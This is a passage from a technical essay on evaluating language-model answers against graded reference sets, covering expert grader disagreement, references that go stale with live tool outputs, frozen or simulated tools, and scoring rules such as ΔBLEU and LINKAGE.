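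Studies outside OpenAI have had mixed results. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated replies to health questions on Reddit in ten areas, such as empathy and recognition of uncertainty. For replies from users tagged as physicians, at least 45% of ratings were negative in nine of the ten areas. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, over 90% were positive in nine of the ten. But someone answering strangers for free is unlikely to take as much care as a paid annotator.

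The result was different in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, where physicians could still add something to AI drafts explaining end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Thirty healthcare professionals rated the explanations' medical validity. An estimated 85.4% of scores were 4 or higher when a physician had revised an AI draft, compared with 64.6% for physicians alone and 53.3% for AI alone. The main analysis found no significant difference between physicians alone and AI alone.

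The question also arises outside medicine. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used real pieces of work from 44 occupations, produced by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compared this work with models' attempts without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human work in 47.6% of comparisons, and models have improved a lot since then. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested replacing the human work with the output of increasingly strong models, so a model-written reference would replace the human gold answer.

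An expert's answer is therefore the best available for some prompts and a poor standard for others, and an evaluator can't tell which without comparing it with alternatives. With a graded set, the evaluator doesn't have to assume either, because a grader scores the physician's answer alongside the models' responses and may give it a 9 or a 5. This helps only if the grader can tell which answers are better.

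### Whether people can grade answers they could not write

Annotators can arguably grade answers they could not write themselves. A physician writing an answer has to remember every relevant point and explain it clearly, while one grading an answer mostly has to recognise whether its points are right, which is usually easier. Similarly, many people who could never derive the correct ratio can see that the gold answer of $-\sqrt{2}$ is wrong, because the ratio cannot be negative.

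The argument is weaker for omissions, because to notice that an answer leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, the grader has to remember the interaction. A graded set might help, because a grader who sees a point in one response can notice that the others lack it. This is a reason to have people grade responses to the same prompt together, although the benefit is only plausible so far.

Chandra and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that experts can grade answers to problems they got wrong themselves. Their experts had written wrong solutions and recognised the errors after Astra's answers prompted them to recheck. But a calculation could settle each of those cases, and there is often no such test for a treatment plan or a legal strategy.

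Grading is also faster than writing a gold answer. Professionals took an average of seven hours to complete each GDPval task, while graders took an average of over an hour for each comparison. But the time saved shrinks quickly as the number of responses grows. If three experts each spent an hour on each of four responses, grading the set would take twelve hours of expert time, more than writing one gold answer.

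Expert graders agree only moderately. In GDPval they agreed 71% of the time, and the reviewers in the physics audit gave matching labels on 71% of the questions that two of them reviewed. For HealthBench, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%. It also analyses 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion, and finds that they split on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. With two graders in a typical case, that implies a kappa of only about 0.36.

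Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of the disagreement. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the individual case, including how a particular physician reacted to it. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. An evaluator would gain little from dismissing harsh graders. Collecting more grades for each response should help more, because individual reactions partly cancel out.

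Borgohain and Mariathas also conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagree on borderline ones. That would suit a graded set, where scores of 9 and 1 could be reliable even if 5 and 6 were interchangeable. But the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they measured a response's quality by the share of physicians who passed it, and near-unanimous votes leave little room for disagreement by definition. When they excluded the vote being analyzed from that share, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation.

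High agreement would not prove that the graders were right, since two people can share a misconception. The risk is greater when the graders are not experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) argues that a novice reading a medical answer might focus on its tone or length, while a clinician would check whether it judges the urgency correctly. The paper bases this claim on research into how experts think and does not test it on graders of AI responses.

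*Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which citations significantly increased people's trust in a chatbot's output, even when the citations were random. Trusting an answer isn't quite the same as grading it, but a grader who gives credit just because an answer lists sources would make the same mistake. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), 17 practitioners reviewed answers about life cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal, and found that some models invented up to 40% of their citations.

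Those practitioners' ratings also show how an overall grade can hide a fault. They generally rated the models' accuracy as "average" or "good", but when asked separately whether an answer contained anything inaccurate or misleading, they said yes for 37% of responses. A reference graded 7 could mislead a judge if the grader knew about a false statement in it but recorded only the number.

### What to do when experts disagree

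Some disagreement comes from the prompt. In the HealthBench data, missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, though these problems explained only about 3% of the total variation. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Perhaps physicians can agree that a response handles a question well even when nobody knows the answer.

Other disagreements are among experts in the field. Donaldson and colleagues note that estimates of emissions from bioenergy range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, depending on what the analyst counts and what they assume about the soil. Grading against a gold answer with a single figure would penalise a competent analyst who made different but defensible choices.

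One approach is to merge the experts' views. For Lighthouse, a chatbot for exploring archives of the civil rights movement in South Carolina, Aydin and colleagues create a "gold standard" for subjective questions by aggregating answers from independent experts. They also explain that historians may be uneasy about this, because professional historians are sceptical of the idea of ground truth and accept that seemingly opposite accounts can both be true. For example, the traditional account dates the movement from the Supreme Court's school desegregation decision in 1954 to the Voting Rights Act of 1965, while other historians argue for a "long" movement that does not fit those dates.

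A merged answer can present both positions, as a good historian might. But it can also make a strong case for one position look incomplete, and careless merging could produce a compromise that none of the experts would defend. The merged answer also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed.

Goldfarb and colleagues keep the disagreement visible for longer. Forum AI, the company where several of them work, builds automated judges from written standards that experts develop. When two experts disagree about a response, a senior expert decides the case, and repeated disagreement leads the team to revise the standard. Two experts using this method reached a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.72 on whether AI news answers were neutral. The team treats some remaining differences as "reasonable pluralism", meaning that well-informed people simply disagree.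 It then asks a larger group and, if they cannot agree, uses the majority's answer. The resulting label is usable, but it doesn't show whether the vote was four to three or seven to zero.

Zhai and colleagues more cautiously labelled unresolved HLE questions "uncertain" and recorded what kind of expertise would settle them. This avoids false precision, but using this approach for graded sets would remove many of the prompts they are supposed to be useful for.

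A graded set could instead store every expert's grade. Suppose three historians grade two answers about the dates of the civil rights movement. A forceful defence of the traditional dates gets 9, 8 and 3, and a bland summary of both positions gets 6, 7 and 7. Both answers average about 6.7, so an evaluator who sees only the averages would treat them as equivalent references and miss the historians' disagreement over the first. Two graders would still be too few, because a 9 and a 3 could mean that the field is divided or that one grader misread the answer.

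## Prompts whose answer depends on live tool outputs

A gold answer that experts agreed on and checked carefully can still be wrong a week later if the prompt asks about something that changes, such as a share price, tomorrow's concert programme or the cheapest flight on Friday. To answer such a prompt, a model has to call a *tool*, an outside program such as a search engine, a price feed or a calendar. The gold answer records what the tool returned when the annotator used it, but the model being judged may answer months later.

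Facts that change slowly also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, compared the gold answers in five factual benchmarks with facts they retrieved from the web in July 2025. Among questions whose answers change over time, 24% to 64% of the gold answers differed from the current ones, depending on the benchmark. One gold answer still named China as the most populous country instead of India. In the worst case, a model lost the mark on 24% of these questions despite giving the current answer. The figures are rough, because human reviewers found that about 10% of the retrieved answers did not match the evidence, and a retrieval error looks the same as an outdated gold answer.

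### Changes in the value, the source and the route

Sometimes a tool still works but returns a different value. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) recorded successful runs by *agents*, models that work through a task in several tool calls, and later repeated the same calls. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned an identical result and 67% a different one. Only 0.4% failed because the tool itself had changed, although another 320 calls failed for unclear reasons. Most of the time, then, the tool works normally and the evaluator sees no error message when the reference is out of date. The share of unchanged results varied widely by subject. It was 90% for software development tools, compared with 19% to 25% for searches of scholarly and government sources.

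The source can also change while the value stays the same. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) tested programs that extract facts from web pages, using saved pages from the early 2010s and the current versions of those pages. It included only pages where the correct value had not changed. With GPT-4o, the accuracy score of the methods that read the page's code still fell by about 15% on average, because the sites had new layouts. A script that looks up the answer may therefore break even when a stored answer is still correct.

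Finally, two agents can use different searches and reach different acceptable answers. If a user asks for a place to stay near a stadium, one agent may search holiday flats and another hotels, and both may find a good room. A fresh lookup can't show which answer is better. Open prompts pose the same problem, but here it is harder because each agent has also seen different information.

### Storing a program instead of an answer

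For changing values, the evaluator can store instructions for finding the answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LiveSearch*, do this for financial questions. Each item in their benchmark has three parts,

$$(\text{text},\ \pi,\ \tau),$$

where the text is the question, $\pi$ is a short program that looks up the answer in a professional data service, and $\tau$ is a rule for how closely a candidate must match it. One question asks for the closing price of the carmaker Beijing Automotive on the latest trading day. The wording never changes and never includes a date. Every day an automatic job updates the dates in the program, runs it and saves the result as that day's gold answer. A language model writes the wording when the researchers create the question, but the program is already fixed by then, so the model never chooses the answer.

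Wang and colleagues followed 109 questions from 14 to 16 September 2026. The gold answer changed at least once for 76 of them (70%). They then submitted old gold answers as if they were a candidate's:

| Gold answers saved on | Scored on | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | 15 September | 66 of 109 (61%) |
| 15 September | 16 September | 68 of 109 (62%) |
| 14 September | 16 September | 71 of 109 (65%) |

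Nearly all the loss of accuracy happened within a day. Old answers can also become right again by chance. Four answers from 14 September failed on the 15th and passed on the 16th, after the values had moved back.

The 70% figure applies only to this mix of questions, not to live prompts in general. Wang and colleagues chose questions whose answers they expected to change daily, and many were about share prices. All 18 questions on US share trading changed, while interest rates and similar figures barely moved. One deposit rate was 1.30% on all three days, taken from a 15 January observation that was still the latest figure. The evaluator therefore needs to know when the source last published a new value, because the age of an answer does not show whether it is out of date.

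Six models answered the questions with ordinary web search and no access to the data service. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest with 76.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 76.2%. GPT-6 Astra and Step 5 Preview both scored 74.5%, GLM-5.3 scored 73.3%, and Kimi K3 scored 70.9%. The researchers had dropped question types that every model in a trial run answered correctly, so the scores would probably have been higher without that filtering.

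Some errors came from sources that define a figure differently. For the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds, some agents reported 1.247% from a website that collects such figures, while the official value was 1.2439%. Some Hong Kong share prices depend on how the source adjusts for past dividends and share splits. Running a program keeps the gold answer current but still provides only one, so a candidate can lose marks for a defensible choice if the question doesn't specify the definition, as with the bioenergy estimates.

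### Scripts that read public websites

LiveSearch depends on a paid data service that outside researchers can't freely use. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RT-QA, a benchmark that uses public websites instead. It has 320 questions in Chinese on subjects such as weather, sport and finance. Each comes with a Python script that visits a website and extracts the answer while the candidate is working on the question. An agent running on Claude 4.5 wrote the scripts. It produced a script in 71% of attempts, and 96.3% of those scripts passed a human check.

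One question is whether China's National Centre for the Performing Arts has any performances tomorrow. The script reads the clock, works out tomorrow's date and looks it up in the theatre's calendar. On 31 October 2025 it found no performances, and on 1 November it found three.

During the test period, about 5% of the scripts stopped working because websites had changed. Each time, a second agent examined the new page and successfully rewrote the script. Repair starts when a script crashes, returns nothing or returns something obviously invalid, so it can miss a believable wrong answer. In the theatre example, both published outputs give "tomorrow" as 1 November, including the one from 1 November itself. This is presumably a misprint, but a script with that fault would run without errors and supply a wrong gold answer.

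Eight models took the test over six days in January 2026, with average scores from 30.7% (Qwen3-235B) to 46.5% (Doubao-Seed-1.8). These models are now old, and the questions and tools differ from LiveSearch's, so the gap between the two sets of scores is weak evidence of progress. In 20% of failures, the agent relied on the short extracts in the search results and never opened the page. Agents also mixed up dates. One question described a city by an institute founded there in October 2025 and asked which exhibitions were starting at its museum "this month". The agent correctly identified Shenzhen but searched for exhibitions in October 2025 instead of January 2026, the current month.

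GPT-5.2 judged one model's answers to 109 questions three times, and 326 of its 327 verdicts matched the human ones.

Another approach is to replace the questions. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) generates new questions from facts that have recently changed in Wikidata, a public database, and runs a query to confirm that each question has exactly one answer. This stops models from answering from memory, but each batch starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished.

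### A flight price with four kinds of reference

Neither LiveSearch nor RT-QA uses several model responses. To see what they could add, suppose the prompt is "What is the cheapest direct flight from London to Lisbon on Friday?" An evaluator collects references on Monday, when the lowest fare is €92. By the time two candidates answer on Thursday, it has risen to €118. Candidate P finds the €118 fare and warns that it excludes luggage. Candidate Q repeats €92 from an old web page.

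| Reference | What it contains | Likely verdict on P | Likely verdict on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer from Monday | €92 | Wrong | Right |
| Graded responses from Monday | €92 with a luggage warning (9), €92 alone (6), €105 (3) | Good advice, wrong price | Right price, little advice |
| Responses from three models on Thursday | €118, €118, €131 | Right | Wrong |
| Live check on Thursday | €118 from the airlines' price feed | Right | Wrong |

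Monday's graded responses go out of date just as the gold answer does, and having several may make the problem worse. Two of them agree on €92, which a judge could take as confirmation, and P's price is further from €92 than the €105 in the lowest-graded response. However, the difference between the 9 and the 6 still shows on Thursday that the grader valued a luggage warning.

The live check is the easiest way to grade the price correctly. It doesn't cover the luggage warning, though, so it can't distinguish P from a third candidate that only writes "€118".

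### Responses produced at the same time as the candidate

*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of fresh responses. Its 101 tasks require an average of 5.4 tool calls. For each task, people and models prepared a step-by-step plan and checked it in at least three runs. During the test, a reference agent follows the plan while the candidate works on the same task and is free to take a different approach. A judge then compares the two results, which were produced at the same time.

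On a sample of 30 tasks, the judge's scores for the results agreed with those of human experts, with a weighted kappa (which counts near misses as partial agreement) above 0.85. The best model, GPT-5, completed 58.4% of the 101 tasks. Yin and colleagues attribute the high agreement to the tasks having definite answers, so that the judge mainly has to handle differences in format. The study therefore supports using fresh references when answers are definite. It doesn't test open recommendations, and it uses one reference that is supposed to be correct rather than several of varying quality.

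Even a fresh reference can be wrong. In one task, the agent must find the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools", but the published plan uses the query "AI art generator tutorial". An agent that searched for the phrase in the task could find different videos and fail. In DynamicMCPBench, human reviewers considered 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct, although each task came from a run that had apparently reached its goal. Kamiński and colleagues therefore ignore the final answer and score whether the agent made the necessary tool calls and obtained the necessary values.

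Grading is also difficult because a person might take an hour to grade Thursday's three flight responses, and the fare could change in that time. Results from LiveSearch suggest that reusing old grades would be unreliable, since a model whose response earned a 9 on Monday may not earn a 9 again. Wang and colleagues compared answers from 14 and 16 September on 85 questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 right on each date, but 11 of its right answers had become wrong and 11 wrong ones right. Six of the new errors were on questions with the same gold answer on both dates. These were single runs, so chance may explain much of the change, but chance would affect a reused grade just as much.

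Ungraded fresh responses can still help when nobody has a plan or a script. If three models report €118 and the candidate reports €92, the evaluator has a good reason to check. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the models may have used the same website. If several agents report a bond yield of 1.247%, the official figure may still be different.

### Responses stored with their tool outputs

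The evaluator can also store each response with everything its tools returned. Monday's best flight response would then come with its list of fares, the lowest of which was €92. Thursday's candidate has its own list, with a lowest fare of €118. A judge can check each answer against its own list and compare how well the two models used their tool results. The prices no longer have to match, and the 9 remains a fair grade for Monday's response because the evidence behind it is still available. A human grader can also take as long as necessary.

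Nobody seems to have tested a graded set of this kind, but *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested part of the idea. In its benchmark of 2,620 conversations, a simulated user makes a vague request and then two follow-ups. The judge reads the agent's answer with its tool calls and their outputs, and decides whether the agent met the request. Its verdicts had a kappa of 0.68 with human verdicts, which is lower than in LiveMCP-101, but the comparison is loose because the tasks and the versions of kappa differ.

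The judge in ToolTurns receives only the tool outputs from the current request. If an agent reuses a fact that it looked up earlier in the conversation, the judge may find no evidence for it and treat it as made up. Gholami and colleagues have not measured how often this changes a verdict. To avoid the problem, a stored response would need to be kept with all the tool outputs from its conversation.

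Even with a complete record, the judge has to check whether the agent searched for the right thing, as well as whether it reported the results correctly. In the flight example, an agent that searched for Saturday and accurately reported Saturday's lowest fare would be consistent with its tool outputs but give the wrong answer. Among the nine models in the study, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest score for consistency between its statements and its tool outputs, but it made the fewest tool calls and met only 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest share.

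### Frozen and simulated tools

An evaluator can keep values from changing by giving every model the same recorded tool outputs. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *StableToolBench* after retesting the tools in ToolBench, a large earlier benchmark, and finding that only 44.4% of calls still worked. When an agent calls a tool, their system first looks for a saved response to the same call. If there is none, it tries the real tool. If that fails, a language model generates a response from the tool's documentation and up to five real examples. The system saves the result for later calls.

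ToolTurns runs on these saved and simulated responses. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, meeting 69.6% of the requests and all three requests in 39.8% of conversations. An answer succeeds if it fits the tool outputs, whether or not they are true. If the simulator returns a €70 flight that doesn't exist, an agent that reports it accurately still succeeds.

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely simulated tool responses resemble real ones. For successful calls to tools outside its training data, a model trained as a simulator had a BLEU score of 35.6 out of 100, compared with 13.4 for GPT-4o. The trained simulator scored much higher, between 74 and 86, on tools it had trained on. BLEU measures shared wording, so one wrong price in a long response would hardly lower the score. The results therefore don't show how often a simulated value is correct.

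Using only recorded outputs avoids invented facts but restricts the agent's choices. In DynamicMCPBench, a call that the reference run never made returns an error, so an agent can fail by taking a sensible new route. Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of the passes in one model's results but with only 74% of the verdicts overall, so many of the failures were probably acceptable runs. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this restriction by giving agents working tools that read from 11 fixed databases, so any call the tools allow gets a real response. Despite the benchmark's name, the data never change, so it can't test whether an agent finds current information.

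Web search is harder to freeze because the order of results matters too. *OWE-Bench* (2026) uses a search service limited to material from before a chosen date. An audit found later or undatable content in only 3 of 300 sessions searching for research papers. But the service does not rank results as a search engine would have on that date. It slightly favours papers that became well known afterwards, about as much as live search does. An agent that reads only the top results, as many did in RT-QA, could therefore behave differently than it would have at the time.

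Freezing the tools' outputs keeps graded sets from going out of date. If Thursday's candidate is given Monday's fares, €92 is the right answer and Monday's grades still apply. But the evaluator gets no evidence of how the agent performs on the live web, where pages change and, as *TimeWarp* (2026) points out, websites increasingly block automated visitors.

### Which live prompts code can check

Code can check an answer when someone can state in advance where to look and what counts as a match. This is true of a closing price or a list of tomorrow's performances, and also of much longer tasks. One task in LiveMCP-101 requires the agent to identify a basketball team from a clue and list every Airbnb property that costs $150 to $160 a night and is within a 12-minute walk of the team's arena. Although the task takes many steps, code can still check whether the list is complete and correct.

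Suppose the parent who wants the tickets instead asks, "Where should we stay?" Code can still reject a flat that is over budget, too far away or already booked, but it can't choose between a quiet flat ten minutes away and a noisier one next to the arena. That choice requires comparing responses or applying a list of criteria, and examples of better and worse recommendations could help a judge make it. The live check should come first, because even a well-written plan is useless if it depends on a sold-out flight.

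Some questions about live data have no answer to look up yet. For example, the right answer to "Should I book this flight now or wait?" depends on what the fare does next. An evaluator could wait to find out, but a single outcome is poor evidence about the quality of the advice. A recommendation to book at €92 could be sensible even if the airline happened to hold a sale the next day. A judge could still compare the reasons given in different responses, provided it knew which tool outputs each model had received before responding.

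## How a set of graded responses becomes a score

An evaluator needs a rule for scoring each candidate response against the graded references. The simplest rules measure how closely the candidate resembles the references. Others use a judge to decide whether the candidate or a reference is better, so a candidate can score well without resembling any of them.

The four notes to the neighbour, graded 9, 6, 4 and 1, can also show how the similarity rules differ when there are two new candidates to score. Candidate P is a polite request that proposes trying quiet hours for a week. Candidate Q paraphrases note D, the threat to call the landlord. The similarity values below are hypothetical, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each weight is the grade divided by 5, minus 1, which puts the grades on a scale from −1 to +1.

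| Reference | Grade | Weight | Similarity to P | Similarity to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 6 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 1 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

| Rule | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Best match: the highest similarity | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average match: the mean similarity | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Grade-weighted match: the sum of weight × similarity | 0.36 | −0.68 |

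Best match puts the threat first and average match can't separate the two notes. Only the rule that uses the grades prefers P.

### Best match and average match

Under best match, a candidate needs to resemble only one reference. Tang and colleagues used this rule with their rewrites. According to *References Matter* (2025), a study of how reference summaries affect evaluation, BERTScore and METEOR, another word-matching measure, also use it when there are several references. The rule works with a judge too. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 100 how consistent an answer was with each reference, and the highest rating became the answer's score.

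Comparing a response with several references suits tasks that have several acceptable answers. *LLM-Based Multi-Reference Evaluation for Efficient and Robust Assessment of Phrase Break Annotations* (2026) used this method to evaluate annotations of where a reader should pause in a sentence. A sentence often has several good patterns of pauses, so comparison with a single reference rejected too many of them. With several references generated by a language model, the average gap between automatic and human acceptance rates fell to about 7% for the patterns that people considered acceptable.

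Best match works only if every reference is good, though, because a candidate that copies the worst response in a graded set gets top marks. The evaluator could first remove every reference below some grade, but then the weak responses would contribute nothing. Best match also can't credit a correct answer that all the references omit. Averaging the ratings of several judges doesn't help, because judges that see only the references all make this error, as Feng and colleagues point out.

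Average match rewards a candidate for being typical of the set, which suits open prompts poorly because two good responses may have little in common. *References Matter* scored human-written news summaries against other people's summaries of the same articles, and their ROUGE scores averaged only 28.5 out of 100. Low scores are harmless if they are equally low for every system. Average ROUGE also kept system rankings more stable than maximum ROUGE did when the researchers swapped in different human references, probably because one lucky match can't decide an average. But for a graded set, average match has the same basic fault as best match, since resembling D raises the score as much as resembling A.

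Judges can also compare responses separately with each reference and take a majority vote. The gain seems small when all the references are good. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), average accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.3% with five.

### Matches weighted by grade

*ΔBLEU* (Galley, Brockett and colleagues, 2015) introduced grades into the calculation, adapting BLEU to programs that reply to Twitter messages. A message can have many good replies, but a recorded conversation contains only one. The researchers therefore searched 29 million exchanges for replies to similar messages and added the 15 closest matches to each message's set of replies. They also added the message itself, as if a program had repeated it back. Five crowdworkers rated each reply, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to +1.

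The reference set includes bad replies as well as good ones. For example, one message expresses sympathy for two disappointed cousins. The original reply, "they were very disappointed!!!", has a weight of 0.6, while "the weather in russia is very cool", taken from another conversation, has a weight of −0.7.

In place of each share that BLEU calculates, for single words and for longer runs, ΔBLEU uses

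$$p_n = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{g \in G_n(c_i)} \max_{j:\, g \in r_{ij}} \big( w_{ij}\, m_{ij}(g) \big)}{\sum_i \sum_{g \in G_n(c_i)} \max_j \big( w_{ij}\, k_i(g) \big)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the candidate for prompt $i$, $r_{ij}$ is the $j$-th reference for that prompt, and $w_{ij}$ is the reference's weight. $G_n(c_i)$ is the set of all runs of $n$ words in the candidate, and $g$ is one of them. The count $k_i(g)$ is how often $g$ occurs in the candidate, and $m_{ij}(g)$ is the smaller of its counts in the candidate and the reference.

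Each run of words in the candidate gets the highest weight among the references that contain it, or zero if none do. The denominator is what the candidate would have scored if all its words had come from the reference with the highest weight. Each prompt needs at least one reference with a positive weight to keep the denominator above zero. If every weight is 1, the formula becomes ordinary BLEU.

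Suppose a candidate has four different words and there are two references, one weighted 0.9 and the other −0.6:

| Word in the candidate | Where it occurs | Credit in BLEU | Credit in ΔBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reference weighted 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second | Reference weighted 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Third | Only the reference weighted −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Fourth | Neither | 0 | 0 |

$$\text{BLEU precision} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75 \qquad \text{ΔBLEU precision} = \frac{0.9 + 0.9 - 0.6 + 0}{4 \times 0.9} = \frac{1.2}{3.6} \approx 0.33$$

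Without the bad reference, both scores would be 0.50. Adding it lowers the ΔBLEU score to 0.33 but raises the BLEU score to 0.75, because BLEU credits the candidate for a word that only a bad reply contains. A bad reference is useful only if the scoring rule takes its low rating into account. Words that good and bad replies share, such as "the", keep their positive weight and do not lower the candidate's score.

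The results show the same pattern. Galley and colleagues collected separate human ratings of replies from seven systems. They compared the systems in pairs, on groups of 100 replies, and checked whether the difference in metric scores correlated with the difference in human ratings. The table gives Spearman's rho, a correlation between two rank orders that is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

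| References used | BLEU | ΔBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply only | 0.260 | 0.280 |
| Replies weighted 0.6 or more | 0.343 | 0.405 |
| All replies | 0.318 | 0.484 |

Adding the lower-rated replies made BLEU worse and ΔBLEU better, but many of those replies were mediocre rather than bad. Galley and colleagues found that negatively weighted references helped, though they describe the improvement as "not pronounced", and most of their references had positive weights. The study is therefore better evidence for grading references than for deliberately collecting bad ones.

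ΔBLEU still matches words, so a new threat can go unpenalized if its wording differs from D's, and a friendly note can be penalized for offering to ask the landlord about carpets. A judge that compares meaning would make fewer of these mistakes, but a grade-weighted match would still give little credit to a good note whose idea appears in none of the references.

### Wins, losses and ranks

For open prompts, it makes more sense to ask which response is better. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *LINKAGE*, write the score for weighted wins and losses as

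$$\text{Score}(c) = \sum_j w_j \, f(c, r_j),$$

where $f$ is 1 if the candidate $c$ beats reference $r_j$, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie, and $w_j$ depends on the reference's grade. With a single reference for each prompt, all from the same model, this becomes the anchor method that *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) studies.

The alternative is to show the judge the whole list in order of quality and ask where the candidate belongs.

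Consider two more notes to the neighbour. Candidate R is polite and names the hour but leaves no phone number. Candidate S is curt and forgets the hour, though it makes no threat. If note A is the gold answer, both candidates lose to it and receive the same score. The full set separates them:

| Candidate | Against A (9) | Against B (6) | Against C (4) | Against D (1) | Wins minus losses | Place in the list |
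|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Loss | Win | Win | Win | +2 | Second |
| S | Loss | Loss | Loss | Win | −2 | Fourth |

The basic advantage of a graded set over a single strong reference is that the lower references distinguish among candidates that all fall short of the best one. Once the candidates are all better than the best reference, the set can no longer separate them, because they all win every comparison and tie for first place.

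With a consistent judge, the two rules always put candidates for one prompt in the same order. A candidate in second place has lost to the reference above it and beaten those below, so its place determines its wins and losses. Changing the weights can't reverse the order as long as they are positive. It does change how much each place is worth, which matters when the evaluator adds up scores from several prompts:

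| Place | Score with equal weights of 1 | Score with grades as weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 20 |
| Second | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | −10 |
| Fourth | −2 | −18 |
| Fifth | −4 | −20 |

Suppose one model finishes first on one prompt and third on another, while a second model finishes second on both. They tie at 4 points with equal weights, but the first model wins by 10 points to 4 when the grades are used as weights. This weighting mainly rewards beating the best reference. Moving from fifth place to fourth adds only 2 points, even though a note in fifth place is worse than a threat. An evaluator who mostly wants to avoid terrible replies should instead give more weight to the low-graded references.

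Counting only wins and losses also ignores the margin, so a narrow loss to A counts the same as a large one. A judge can use a finer scale, such as one in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) that has five verdicts, from much better to much worse, with values from 2 to −2.

A candidate's rank in the list has a similar problem because it ignores the gaps between grades. Fourth place is poor in a set graded 9, 6, 4 and 1 but respectable in a set graded 9, 8, 8 and 7. The evaluator could instead report the grades on either side of the candidate, so that R gets "between 6 and 9" and S gets "between 1 and 4". This makes results easier to compare across prompts if the graders used the same standard for every prompt.

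Ranking the candidate within a list takes only one call to the judge, while separate comparisons take one call per reference, or two if the evaluator swaps the order. But separate comparisons show contradictions that a single place in the list hides, such as when the judge prefers the candidate to A but prefers C to the candidate, even though A is graded above C.

### How LINKAGE builds and uses the list

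Yang and colleagues developed LINKAGE for questions that call for an explanation, opinion or description. There are three ways to build the list, depending on what the evaluator already has:

- *Several graded answers.* The evaluator samples answers from each grade and sorts them from best to worst.
- *One gold answer.* A language model first rewrites the gold answer, so that the best reference doesn't stand out as the only one written by a person. Models then write three worse answers: one that is not convincing enough, one that is unreasonable or misses the question, and one that makes no sense. The prompt includes three worked examples and demands a very large gap in quality. Three models each write a set, and the evaluator picks one answer at random for each level.
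- *No gold answer.* GPT-4 writes the best answer, and the models write the worse ones in the same way.

The judge then receives the question, the sorted list and one candidate. Its instructions explain that the references run from best to worst and that the last ones may be poor or unrelated. With four references, the judge gives a score of 1 if the candidate beats them all and 5 if it is worse than all of them. In some tests, the prompt also included a few demonstrations of the task.

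Yang and colleagues used three datasets. They took 500 Yahoo! Answers questions from ANTIQUE, with about 20 answers each, and 55 search queries from TREC-DL-NF, with about 100 passages each. People had graded the answers and passages in both datasets from 0 to 3. They also used 50 questions from WebGLM with three model answers each, which one annotator with a computer science degree labelled by quality.

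The judges were Mistral-7B and ChatGPT, in the version called GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both are long superseded, so the comparison between methods matters more than the scores themselves. These are the Spearman correlations with human grades when the list came from human-graded answers:

| Method | Mistral, ANTIQUE | Mistral, TREC-DL-NF | ChatGPT, ANTIQUE | ChatGPT, TREC-DL-NF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, no references | 0.250 | 0.277 | 0.312 | 0.364 |
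| Pointwise, with the graded list | 0.252 | 0.338 | 0.311 | 0.429 |
| Pairwise, against each reference | 0.213 | 0.297 | 0.349 | 0.369 |
| LINKAGE, with demonstrations | 0.420 | 0.473 | 0.354 | 0.433 |

LINKAGE's gains with Mistral are large, but part of them comes from the demonstrations. Without the demonstrations, it scored 0.379 on ANTIQUE and 0.354 on TREC-DL-NF, still ahead of the other methods.

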